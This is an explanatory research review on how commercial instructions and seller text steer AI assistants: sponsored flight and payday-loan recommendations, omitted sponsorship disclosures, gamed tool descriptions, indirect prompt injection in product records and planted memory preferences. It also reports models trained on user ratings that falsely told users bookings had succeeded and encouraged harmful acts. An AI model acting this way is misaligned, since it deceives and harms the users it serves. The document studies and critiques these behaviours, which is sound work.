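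Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models least willing to recommend the more expensive flight, and it almost never praised the sponsor's flight more highly, yet it left out the sponsorship 98% of the time. A model that usually gives sound advice may still fail to tell the user about a sponsor. Wu and colleagues call this concealment, but "omission" is the safer word, because the instruction didn't say whether to disclose the sponsorship and the test can't show that a model meant to hide anything.

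The third test gave a general assistant a different instruction, which was to promote certain companies "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". Some users brought a maths problem that the model could solve, and for them the companies were study services. Every model tried to solve the problem, but many also added an advertisement. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47% of its replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while the GPT models added none.

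For other users, the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans. These users were short of rent, needed insulin for a younger brother, or had gambled away their savings. Of the ten models tested, only Claude 4.5 Opus consistently kept the lenders out of its advice. The others recommended them more than 60% of the time, even though the instruction allowed promotion only when it was necessary for the user's benefit.

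### Whether the commission matters

A model might favour a sponsor because it is weighing the site's income against the customer's money, or simply because the prompt told it to. To separate these, Wu and colleagues repeated the flight test with the customer's wealth stated (from $400 to $200,000) and the site's commission set at 1, 10 or 20 per cent. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

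$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\!\left(a + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w\,s_u} + \gamma\,\frac{r\,c_s}{s_c}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $c_s$ and $c_n$ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, $w$ is the customer's wealth and $r$ is the commission rate. The first fraction measures how much the extra cost burdens the customer, and the second measures what the site earns. Dividing by the standard deviations $s_u$ and $s_c$ puts the two on a common scale. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ show how strongly the model responds to each, and $a$ sets how often it recommends the sponsored flight when both are average.

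For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, the fitted weights were $\beta = 0.81$ and $\gamma = 0.35$, and the base rate was 0.33. That base rate is already a probability, so it has to go back into log-odds before anything can be added to it:

$$a = \ln\frac{0.33}{0.67} \approx -0.71.$$

If a customer is rich enough that the extra cost weighs one standard deviation less than average, the sum becomes $-0.71 + 0.81 = 0.10$. Since $\sigma(0.10)$ is about 0.53, the chance of being sent to the more expensive flight rises from 33% to 53%. Raising the site's commission by one standard deviation instead gives $-0.71 + 0.35 = -0.36$, or 41%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same change in the customer's financial position raises the chance from 9% to 56%, while the commission has almost no effect.

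In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) reran this part on GPT-3.5 Turbo in May 2026 and found the same pattern. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by 78 to 80 points, depending on the commission. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by only a few points, and not always upwards.

An agent that put a fixed weight $\lambda$ on the seller's income, as in the hotel example, should change its advice somewhere between a 1% and a 20% commission. With flights at $600 and $1,350, the customer pays $750 more for the sponsored one. At 1% the site earns $13.50 on it, so the model would need a $\lambda$ of about 56 to prefer it. At 20% the site earns $270, and a $\lambda$ of 2.8 would be enough. GPT-3.5 Turbo's advice barely changed with the commission, so it seems to have been following an instruction to favour certain airlines,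 within limits set by what the customer could afford.

Those limits were weak in some models. When the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and less capable model, did so 82.3% of the time.

### Repeating the test

Maier and colleagues also repeated the main experiments on ten models with openly available weights, as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended it more often to richer customers, but the difference was statistically significant for only three models individually. With 100 trials per model, each model's rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.

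Maier and colleagues replicated the general pattern, but not the original base value for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They report that their value, 0.81, is close to the original 0.86, but theirs is in log-odds and the original is a probability. Converted to a probability, 0.81 becomes 69%, which is 17 percentage points lower than the original.

Their first attempt had gone badly wrong, and the reasons bear on how far to trust any of these rates. In both studies a second language model, the judge, read replies and classified them. Maier and colleagues found three errors in their own first version of the software, none of which produced an error message:

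- They had limited the judge to 64 tokens (short pieces of text) per verdict. Judges that reason first used up the limit before giving one, and the software recorded "unclear". The sponsored rate came out at 4.7%, where the original results had led them to expect about 65%.
- Some models returned their answer in a different data field, so the software stored an empty reply.
- The judge could see the models' private reasoning as well as their answers. When the word "sponsor" appeared there, the judge counted the sponsorship as disclosed, though the customer would never have seen it. Omitted sponsorship came out at 3% instead of about 96%.

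Anyone who stopped there would have concluded that models ignore sponsors and are open about them. Even with the errors fixed, the choice of judge affected the results. Three judges read the same 1,000 replies from the open models and put the sponsored rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. Differences of 10 or 20 points between separate studies therefore mean little, but the gap between 83% and 28% within one study is harder to dismiss.

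### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues then tried to protect the customer from the customer's side. They added one of four short requests to the flight question.

| What the customer added | Sponsored recommendations, ten open models (May 2026) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser, not the booking site's | 20.1% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% |
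| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

With the table request, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o made no sponsored recommendations in 200 trials. By comparison, a line in the system prompt telling GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest lowered its rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. In the original study, a similar line backfired with GPT-5.1, which then often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

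The paper's title gives most of the credit to the table, but the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone worked almost as well. The request to disregard sponsorship is more informative because it lowered the rate to 3.7% without saying what to choose. This suggests that the models could judge the flights well enough and that the instruction to sell had swayed their choices.

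Customers have to know that they should ask, and a table can't include a room that the hotel server has left out.

The payday-loan case is harder still. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned payday lending in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 95.8% of theirs. The researchers tried their four requests only on flights, and there is little reason to expect the table to help here, because it works by showing a better option next to the sponsored one. Someone who is short of rent and asks what to do hasn't asked for a loan, and a table of lenders would still point them towards borrowing. They need the model to consider whether they should borrow at all. Maier and colleagues add that people in distress can't shop around, and conclude that safety training by the model's maker is the only control left.

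The loan figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The researchers searched replies for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans counted as a promotion. They estimated this overcount at below 2% after reading 30 replies, which is too small a sample to support that estimate.

### Advice without a sales instruction

Tannenbaum argues in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (21 November 2026) that a general assistant is a poor salesman by default and doesn't push products without being told to, and that this is probably good for buyers. If assistants did push products by default, a sales instruction would add less than the rates above suggest.

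Tannenbaum is the sole author and works for AISO Boost, a company that tracks how its customers' brands appear in AI answers. The paper goes on to argue for specialised sales agents, and cites Tannenbaum's own write-up of a company-affiliated trial of one called Javo. Tannenbaum therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

The main evidence comes from counting replies that contain certain phrases. In 279 conversations from 2023 to 2025 in which people seemed to want help choosing something, 22.6% of the first replies contained a phrase such as "recommend" or "best option", and none contained a phrase that moves a sale along, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In more recent answers from GPT-5.4, these sales phrases appeared in 9.52% of replies to prompts that already mentioned buying or booking, and in almost none of the other replies.

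These counts show that ChatGPT rarely uses the sales phrases found on a shop's checkout page. They don't measure whether its advice favours anyone, because an assistant can steer a customer to the more expensive of two flights without using any such phrases. However, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Lucas G., September 2026), an audit of 1,536 responses, found that ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. Its choices often changed when the question was repeated, which one would not expect of an assistant favouring a sponsor.

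Tannenbaum also ran a small test of a sales instruction, using GPT-5-nano and five invented products. Told to act as a responsible sales representative, the model proposed a concrete next step in all five cases, compared with two as an ordinary assistant. It picked the right product in three cases in both roles. Some replies offered things that the model had no means of providing. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the direction agrees with the flight experiments in that assistants do little selling until they are told to sell.

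### When the prompt only says whom the model works for

An instruction may not have to mention selling to change a model's advice. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) changed only whom a model reported to. In calls made in April 2026, eight models advised a fictional company on whether to cut a research or marketing budget of $75,000 or $80,000. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's income reached a target, and a cut would help reach it. The system prompt said that the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and told it to be objective in every case.

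When the company was about to miss the target, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared with 3.5% for those reporting to the board and 4.3% for those reporting to the auditor. The effect did not appear for an equipment purchase that couldn't affect the bonus.

The difference between these figures is the part that can be attributed to loyalty. Between the chief executive and the auditor, it is 3.8 points, or about $2,900 of a $75,000 budget, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Between the chief executive and the board and auditor combined, it is 4.2 points, which is statistically significant. A follow-up is more convincing. The response was 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's own supervisor and 4.2 when it belonged to another executive. Three of the eight models, including Google's and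 Anthropic's, showed no significant response to the chief executive's bonus.

These shifts are far smaller than those in the flight test, as expected when nobody has asked the model to favour anyone. According to Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Wadi and Ma (2026) varied the party that a shopping agent works for. They state in their title that role assignment "induces sponsorship bias". If so, an add-on that introduces the agent as a hotel group's representative might bias its advice even without instructions about which rooms to recommend.

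A general business goal can also change a model's advice. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, September 2026) gave eight models documents with ambiguous safety warnings. Adding "maximize profitability" to the system prompt made the models 6.8 points more likely to dismiss the warning, and the share of responses that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The mention of profit may not have been the cause, because in a second experiment "sound business judgment" raised dismissals by 7.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.3 points for profit. Only a goal devoted to safety did not change the models' judgment.

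### A newer model, and a quieter method

The flight-booking rates all come from models released in May 2026 or earlier, so they may not describe the assistants people use now. In September 2026, Li tested a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, on a different task. GPT-6 Sol asked a simulated shopper one question. In a separate call, it used the answer to choose between two products without being told which one was sponsored.

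The sponsored product won 40% of the 40 cases when the prompt for the question was neutral, and the same share when the prompt only mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product. It won 70% when the prompt told GPT-6 Sol to ask about the sponsored product's strong point and leave out its rival's.

One of Li's examples shows why this is hard to catch. Two pairs of headphones have equal battery life, but the second is more comfortable and the first is better on another quality. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the other quality answers comfort, because the question didn't offer that quality. The assistant then recommends the second pair, just as it does to a shopper who cares most about comfort. The two conversations are identical, so a reader couldn't tell which shopper got the wrong advice.

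GPT-6 Sol, a newer model, was not swayed by a hint, but it followed an explicit instruction to ask a lopsided question. Li's 40 cases were variations on one template, with invented preferences, and the soft prompt could affect only the question. These results therefore don't show that newer models have stopped favouring sponsored flights.

### Obedience or fault

One defence of the models in these experiments is that they did what the business running them asked. Shops are allowed to promote their own stock, and a model that ignored every commercial instruction would be useless to them. Wu and colleagues call a model's refusal to recommend the sponsored flight "moral override", but a deployer might call it a malfunction. Their term implies that a good assistant should set aside the deployer's request.

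The main test also left little room for compromise. The model had to suggest one flight and, in the trials without reasoning, was instructed to add nothing else. It could not show the sponsored flight first, explain the arrangement and mention that another ticket cost half as much, which might have satisfied everyone.

The defence is weaker where the models had more discretion. Nobody told them to leave out the sponsorship or to recommend payday lenders to people who would be worse off for it, and recommending the lenders went beyond the permission the models had been given. Claude 4.5 Opus did not recommend the lenders under the same instruction, so a model can follow a sales instruction without making such recommendations.

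In case B, where a merchant runs its own assistant, I would therefore separate favouring the merchant's products, which is ordinary obedience, from misleading customers about them, which is a fault no matter who asked for it. The booking site is a less clear-cut example than a hotel's own chat window. Customers know that a hotel will recommend its own rooms, but they go to a booking site to compare airlines and may assume its suggestion is neutral.

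Case C is different because the author of an add-on is not the deployer. A traveller who installs a hotel-search skill to help her find a hotel has not agreed to let the skill's author decide which hotel she should prefer. An agent that follows the author's preference is obeying someone with no right to give that order. But the agent may not be able to tell whose preference it is following, and model makers' rules on whose instructions count only help if the framework shows where each line of text came from.

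Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty* that the companies that develop and deploy agents should owe users a duty of loyalty within the task the user has delegated. The scope of that duty therefore depends on how much the user delegates. A shopper who asks a question in a store's chat window has delegated very little, while someone who tells her own assistant to book a room has handed over the whole decision and usually won't see the rooms it passed over.

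Disclosure also matters more in case C, because the owner of a personal assistant has less reason to suspect a sponsor. She depends on the model to mention one, but most replies in the April 2026 booking test did not.

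## How a seller's text steers an agent the seller does not run

A business that runs its own assistant can put sales instructions in the system prompt. Most sellers cannot do this with the assistant a shopper uses. They control only the text about their own product, such as a tool description, a product page or the results a tool returns. On some live servers, these results already contain ads. An agent is supposed to treat the seller's text as information, but the text can change which tool the agent calls, what it recommends and what it remembers about its user.

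### Choosing a tool by its description

When several tools could do a job, the model picks one based on their names, descriptions and input fields, without seeing how they work. The description is free text that the Model Context Protocol does not validate (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *MCP-38*).

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models pairs of identical tools and edited the description of one tool in each pair. One edit added a sentence calling the tool the most effective for its purpose and recommending its use whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. When several edits were combined, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool over ten times as often as the original. Both models are now old. The tools in each pair were also identical, so users would have lost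 nothing when a model chose the edited one.

Researchers have since tested newer models and asked whether sales language can also lead an agent to a worse tool. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, choose between two listings. Adding four kinds of uncheckable praise to a tool's listing raised its share of picks by about 43 percentage points. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped only about as much as a single superlative.

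Praise led both models to choose tools with numerical limits too low for the task, but never tools that lacked the right region or language. Across four tasks with numerical limits, GPT-5.4-nano picked the inadequate tool 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it. In the worst case, 80% of trials with praise ended with the model choosing a tool limited to 5 MB for a 300 MB file. GPT-5.4-mini made fewer of these mistakes. Wang separated the numerical limits from the others only after seeing the data, so this finding needs to be tested again on new data.

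An agent's choice of tool can also depend on details that don't look like advertising. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) found in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* that changes to a tool's input fields affected models' choices more consistently than changes to its name or description. Five models chose between two email tools that differed only in the name of the recipient field. Changing "to" into "recipient_id" cut a tool's share of the choices to between 1% and 10%, perhaps because the new name suggests an account number. When the user wanted to copy someone in on the email and only one tool allowed this, all five models chose that tool.

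Both studies found that a clear requirement can outweigh presentation. A seller's wording can influence the agent more when the tools look equally suitable or when comparing them takes some arithmetic.

Wang also compared defences. In an earlier exploratory experiment, a "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points for four of five models, while a warning in the system prompt affected only one. Showing limits in separate data fields and removing the sales text raised GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on numerical limits from 49% to 88%. A registry could make this change for every agent that uses it, but would have to check that the fields were accurate.

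### When every seller rewrites its listing

If praise wins customers for one tool, competitors have a reason to copy it. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) simulated this competition using ten real tools that offered Amazon data and ten that offered Instagram data. They ran every tool beforehand to learn which questions it could answer. Each tool had a selling agent, which could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. The agent was instructed to get its tool selected more often, and the prompt mentioned neither honesty nor exaggeration. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol.

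The researchers tried five models as sellers, and all five came to advertise data that their tools usually failed to return. Four of the models exaggerated only mildly, and buyers' success with them never ended more than seven points below where it started. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half the types of data advertised in a description were missing from the sample output the seller had seen. These sellers also copied one another until their descriptions were hard to tell apart. Buyers then mostly took whichever tool was listed first, and their success on the Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would get by choosing at random.

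One extra sentence in the seller's instructions, asking sellers to claim only what their tools return, kept Gemini's exaggeration mild in a shorter rerun. But the vendor writes those instructions and may not want to include that sentence. The buyers also saw only the descriptions, without the prices, vendor names or usage figures that a real registry might show, so the collapse is a warning about markets where agents have only descriptions to judge by.

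### What a sentence on a product page is worth

A seller can also influence the choice between products. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this influence in money. They showed a model two closely matched products, added one sentence to the description of one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Each product carried the sentence equally often, and the one with the sentence came first in half of the trials. If $S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the sentence at a premium of $g$, the value of the sentence is

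$$g^* = \inf\{\,g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\},$$

the smallest premium that cancels its advantage.

For GPT-4o, a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen a pair of headphones was worth 12.9% of the price. A claim of 100,000 customers and first place in sales was worth 21.4%. A claim that only a few were left in stock was worth 1.6%, but at equal prices GPT-4o chose the "scarce" product 95% of the time, so a test at equal prices would have made scarcity look like a powerful tactic. For the tested version of Claude Sonnet, the two sales claims were worth 1.8% and 8.0%, and it usually avoided the product that was running out.

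The researchers treated each added sentence as true, so part of its effect may be a reasonable response to evidence of popularity. They tested only headphones and coffee machines, and GPT-4o is an old model. If the largest sales premium carried over to the hotel example, a hotel could charge about 109 euros for a 90-euro room and the agent would still choose it half the time. The partner's room costs 140 euros, 56% more than its rival, so one boastful sentence would probably not persuade an agent that could see both prices. The seller would gain more by keeping the cheaper room out of the comparison.

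### Turning the assistant's help towards one product

A seller's text can steer an agent if the agent mistakes it for instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how much such instructions could help a seller make a sale. The simulated seller could write only its own product's record and knew nothing about the user.

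Its text steered three things that a personal assistant normally decides for itself:

- what to advance, by keeping the seller's product at the centre of the recommendation;
- how to tie the product to the user's private circumstances, which the assistant could read and the seller could not;
- what further help to offer, such as a checklist for setting up that product.

The text did not change any facts about the products or give the assistant new permissions. The seller did not need the user's data, because the assistant would look up what the user needed and build the sales pitch itself.

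The researchers wrote 24 kinds of task, each with two user profiles and three difficulty levels, for 144 paired tasks per condition. Each task offered three products. The seller's product always met the user's basic requirements, but at the hardest level it was worse and more expensive than its rivals. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six language models each played the user. The table shows how often these simulated users explicitly chose the seller's product, averaged across the six models.

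| Test environment | How the assistant gets information about the user | Neutral text | Steering text | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | It can read the user's local notes | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | A separate step decides whether it should speak up and what it sees | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | The system retrieves relevant memories for it | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

Connecting the product to the user's circumstances increased acceptance the most. When GPT-5 played the user in PARE, directions that only put the product forward raised acceptance from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding the personal connection raised it to 79.9%, while adding offers of help instead lowered it to 34.0%. Using all three raised it to 88.2%. When the researchers replayed proposals to the simulated user, it rejected every one with the wrong configuration, even a long one.

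Part of the gain may have come about because the assistant made little use of the user's notes until the seller's text directed it to them. In PARE with neutral text, GPT-5 almost never connected the seller's product to anything in the notes. In ProPerSim, where the system supplied that information automatically, the gain was less than half as large. With GPT-5 as the user in PARE, the user chose a product in 36% of tasks under neutral text and 90% under steering text. Most of the seller's extra acceptances therefore came from simulated users who would otherwise have chosen nothing, rather than from rivals.

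In a smaller test of 25 tasks, the seller wanted the user to agree to something, such as an event or an unpaid responsibility, over up to five exchanges. The number of tasks in which the user fully agreed rose from two (8%) to six (24%). Immediately after the user resisted, the assistant kept supporting the seller's goal in 31.3% of its replies, up from 20.8%.

These percentages describe simulated users, and real people might be more suspicious or ignore the assistant. The main results also come from one assistant model, GPT-5. The researchers did not test defences against injection, so the study shows what can happen once an agent follows a seller's text, but not how often current agents would do so.

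### Planting a preference in memory

Some companies have already tried to influence assistants beyond a single conversation. Microsoft (2026) reported on 10 February that businesses were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled prompt, which requests a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future. Because the text appears in the box where users type, the assistant may treat it as the user's own request.

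Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in more than a dozen industries including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Free tools for making the buttons were advertised as a way to improve a website's chance of appearing in AI answers.

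Microsoft compares the practice to adware, which stays on a computer and keeps promoting products without the owner's informed consent. The researchers counted attempts, and the report gives no figure for how many changed an assistant's memory or led to a recommendation. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own Copilot.

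One experiment suggests that a planted memory, once saved, can lead an agent to leave out information the user needs. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about topics such as health and money. In one condition, the user first asked for a summary of a web page containing a line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved a false preference for very short answers without warnings every time. Gemini later left out something critical to the decision in 93% of its answers, and DeepSeek did so in 84%, almost always without telling the user. The planted note named no brand, so a user checking her saved memories for advertising could easily miss it.

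### Accurate answers that still steer

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) sorts commercial influence into four tiers, from easiest to hardest to detect. The examples here apply the tiers to the traveller looking for a room in Ghent.

| Tier | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertising | Which product the answer names | The agent recommends the partner's room |
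| Content framing | Which considerations stand out | The agent dwells on comforts that only expensive hotels offer |
| Behavioural redirection | What the user or agent does next | The agent searches with the partner's tool |
| Preference shaping | What the user wants over time | After several trips, she sees the partner's hotels as the normal choice |

Qiu and Mei classify brand associations stored in an agent's memory under the last tier. That may be premature, because a false note first changes what the agent believes about the user, while her preferences may stay the same. If they do, deleting the note would undo much of the harm.

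They define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c).$$

Here $x$ is the promoted product, $u$ is the user's preferences and $c$ is the situation. The first term is the chance that the agent recommends or selects the product under an intervention $\pi$, and the second is the chance without it. The gains in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* are differences of the same kind, measured by what simulated users accepted.

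An answer can be "factually accurate, balanced, and unbiased", in Qiu and Mei's words, and still steer what the user does, for example through the agent's choice of tool. Suppose one hotel tool returns two suitable rooms in Ghent, the partner's tool returns only the more expensive one, at 140 euros, and the agent always recommends the cheapest suitable room it finds. The agent will then recommend the 140-euro room whenever it picks the partner's tool. In Wang's test, praise raised the share of times GPT-5.4-mini picked a tool from 47% to 90%. The same change here would nearly double the recommendations of the more expensive room. The partner's tool leaves out the cheaper room entirely, whereas a low position in search results would still leave it visible.

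The agent could truthfully tell the traveller that the room is quiet, available on Friday and the cheapest its search returned. The same reply would be good advice if no cheaper room existed, so a fact-checker who read only the reply would not find the problem. Cahyono similarly points out that an answer can lose a warning and still be true in every sentence.

Checking for falsehoods would catch invented features, including many of the claims in the *Toolflation* market. To find an omission, an auditor has to know what the agent could have seen and run the same request again without the seller's text. Even without that text, the order of the options can affect the choice. When Wang showed the two small models identical listings, they picked the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second. An auditor would therefore have to repeat each request many times with the options in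 different orders before blaming a seller for the result.

Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, but Qiu and Mei point out that sellers can still reach an ad-free model through the web pages and tools it reads.

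## Whether selling or seeking engagement changes a model's character

In the experiments described so far, researchers measured how a seller's text changed an agent's behaviour in the task the seller cared about. The text might also affect other tasks. For example, an agent with a sales skill installed could become slower to admit a mistake in a spreadsheet, quicker to agree with its user, or more insistent on continuing when the user wants to stop. No published study appears to have tested this by installing a sales or engagement skill and then measuring the agent's behaviour in other tasks. The closest evidence comes from studies that trained models to win customers or approval, and from studies of how other kinds of text affect unrelated tasks.

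### Three depths of change

How long a commercial aim lasts, and who could discover it, depends on where it is stored.

| Where the aim is stored | What happens when the user removes the add-on | Where someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the context, such as a skill or tool description | The aim is gone by the next session | The add-on's files or the server's tool list |
| Memory or persona files | It stays until someone edits the file | The user's own files |
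| The model's weights | It stays until someone restores the original weights | Only in the model's behaviour |

Most add-ons supply only text. A few also reach the user's files, like the malicious skill that rewrote its agent's statement of purpose. Changing the weights takes training, and a skill can't retrain a model that runs on a provider's servers. But people who run open models themselves can download an adapter, a small file of numbers that modifies the weights. In LoRA, a common method for making adapters, a weight matrix $W$ becomes

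$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $r$ is 16, then $A$ and $B$ hold 131,072 numbers between them, compared with almost 16.8 million in $W$. Unloading the adapter restores the original model. While it is loaded, it affects every conversation, and nothing in the context reveals it.

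### "Moloch's Bargain"

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained adapters for two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, or social media posts about news articles. They were prompted to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

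GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience using 20 short character biographies. The published examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each character, the model read two messages about the same item, wrote down the character's thoughts and chose one message.

El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and trained the model to make that output more likely. For a source item $a$ and a winning output $m_y$, training minimises

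$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the output. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the thoughts $t_i$ of all 20 characters about the two messages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TFB}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} - \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2).$$

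The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the win rate against the untrained model exceeds 50%, in percentage points. GPT-4o checked the messages for faults.

| Goal and model | Gain | Misleading claims (sales) or figures not in the source (votes, engagement) | Populist language (votes) or encouragement of unsafe acts (engagement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | – |
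| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% | – |
| Votes, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Votes, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Engagement, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Engagement, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Nine of the ten fault rates rose after training. The exception was the rate of invented figures in Llama's social media posts, which fell. In Qwen's posts, invented figures nearly tripled, the largest change of all. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Rejection fine-tuning had broadly similar effects. It raised Qwen's rate of misleading pitches by 57%, even though the pitches won almost no extra sales.

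The evidence on sales is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60% under text feedback, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o's three checks of the untrained model varied by more than that, from 1.76% to 2.54%. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, misleading pitches and populist language still increased on average, but invented election figures did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

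El and Zou also tested whether real people preferred the trained model's pitches. Paid participants each judged about 25 of 49 pairs of product descriptions. They chose the description from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. The statistical test overstates the certainty of this result because it treated all 925 choices as independent, even though each person made many of them. The experiment also doesn't show that false claims persuaded people, because El and Zou did not compare misleading pitches with accurate ones.

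El and Zou describe their results as "emergent misalignment", a term that usually refers to bad behaviour spreading from a narrow training task to unrelated questions. But they tested the models only on the kinds of message they had trained them to write. Their results therefore suggest that competition can make a model less honest when selling, but not that it makes the model less honest in general.

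### Training for approval

Models trained to please users provide better evidence of spread. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant's booking tool returned an error. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it admitted this, and it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage violence, theft or drug use when users wanted such encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else.

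The harmful behaviour often carried over from one setting to another, but scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often barely changed. Attempts to prevent the behaviour sometimes backfired. When the researchers removed training conversations that another model judged harmful, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them.

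Companies have since met similar problems in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that proved too sycophantic. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the problem in combination with other changes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training engaging chat models for a live service, advises against training directly on predicted ratings. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the ratings rewarded flattery.

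*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) showed how training a model on users' emotional reactions can affect people who want a frank answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the reactions of simulated users, varying the share who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts asking whether the poster was at fault in a dispute, and treated the community's verdict as the correct answer. For every 10 percentage points added to the share of approval-seekers, the share of at-fault posters the model cleared rose by 3 to 4 points.

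The model might have become worse at telling who was at fault, or simply readier to approve of everyone. To separate these, let $H$ be the share of blameless posters whom the model clears and $F$ the share of at-fault posters whom it clears. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the model distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower $c$ means that it approves more readily. The untrained model cleared 61% and 34%, which gives a $d'$ of 0.69 and a $c$ of 0.07. A model that cleared 73% and 47% would have the same $d'$, but its $c$ would be −0.27. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of change: $c$ fell as the share of approval-seekers grew, while $d'$ did not.

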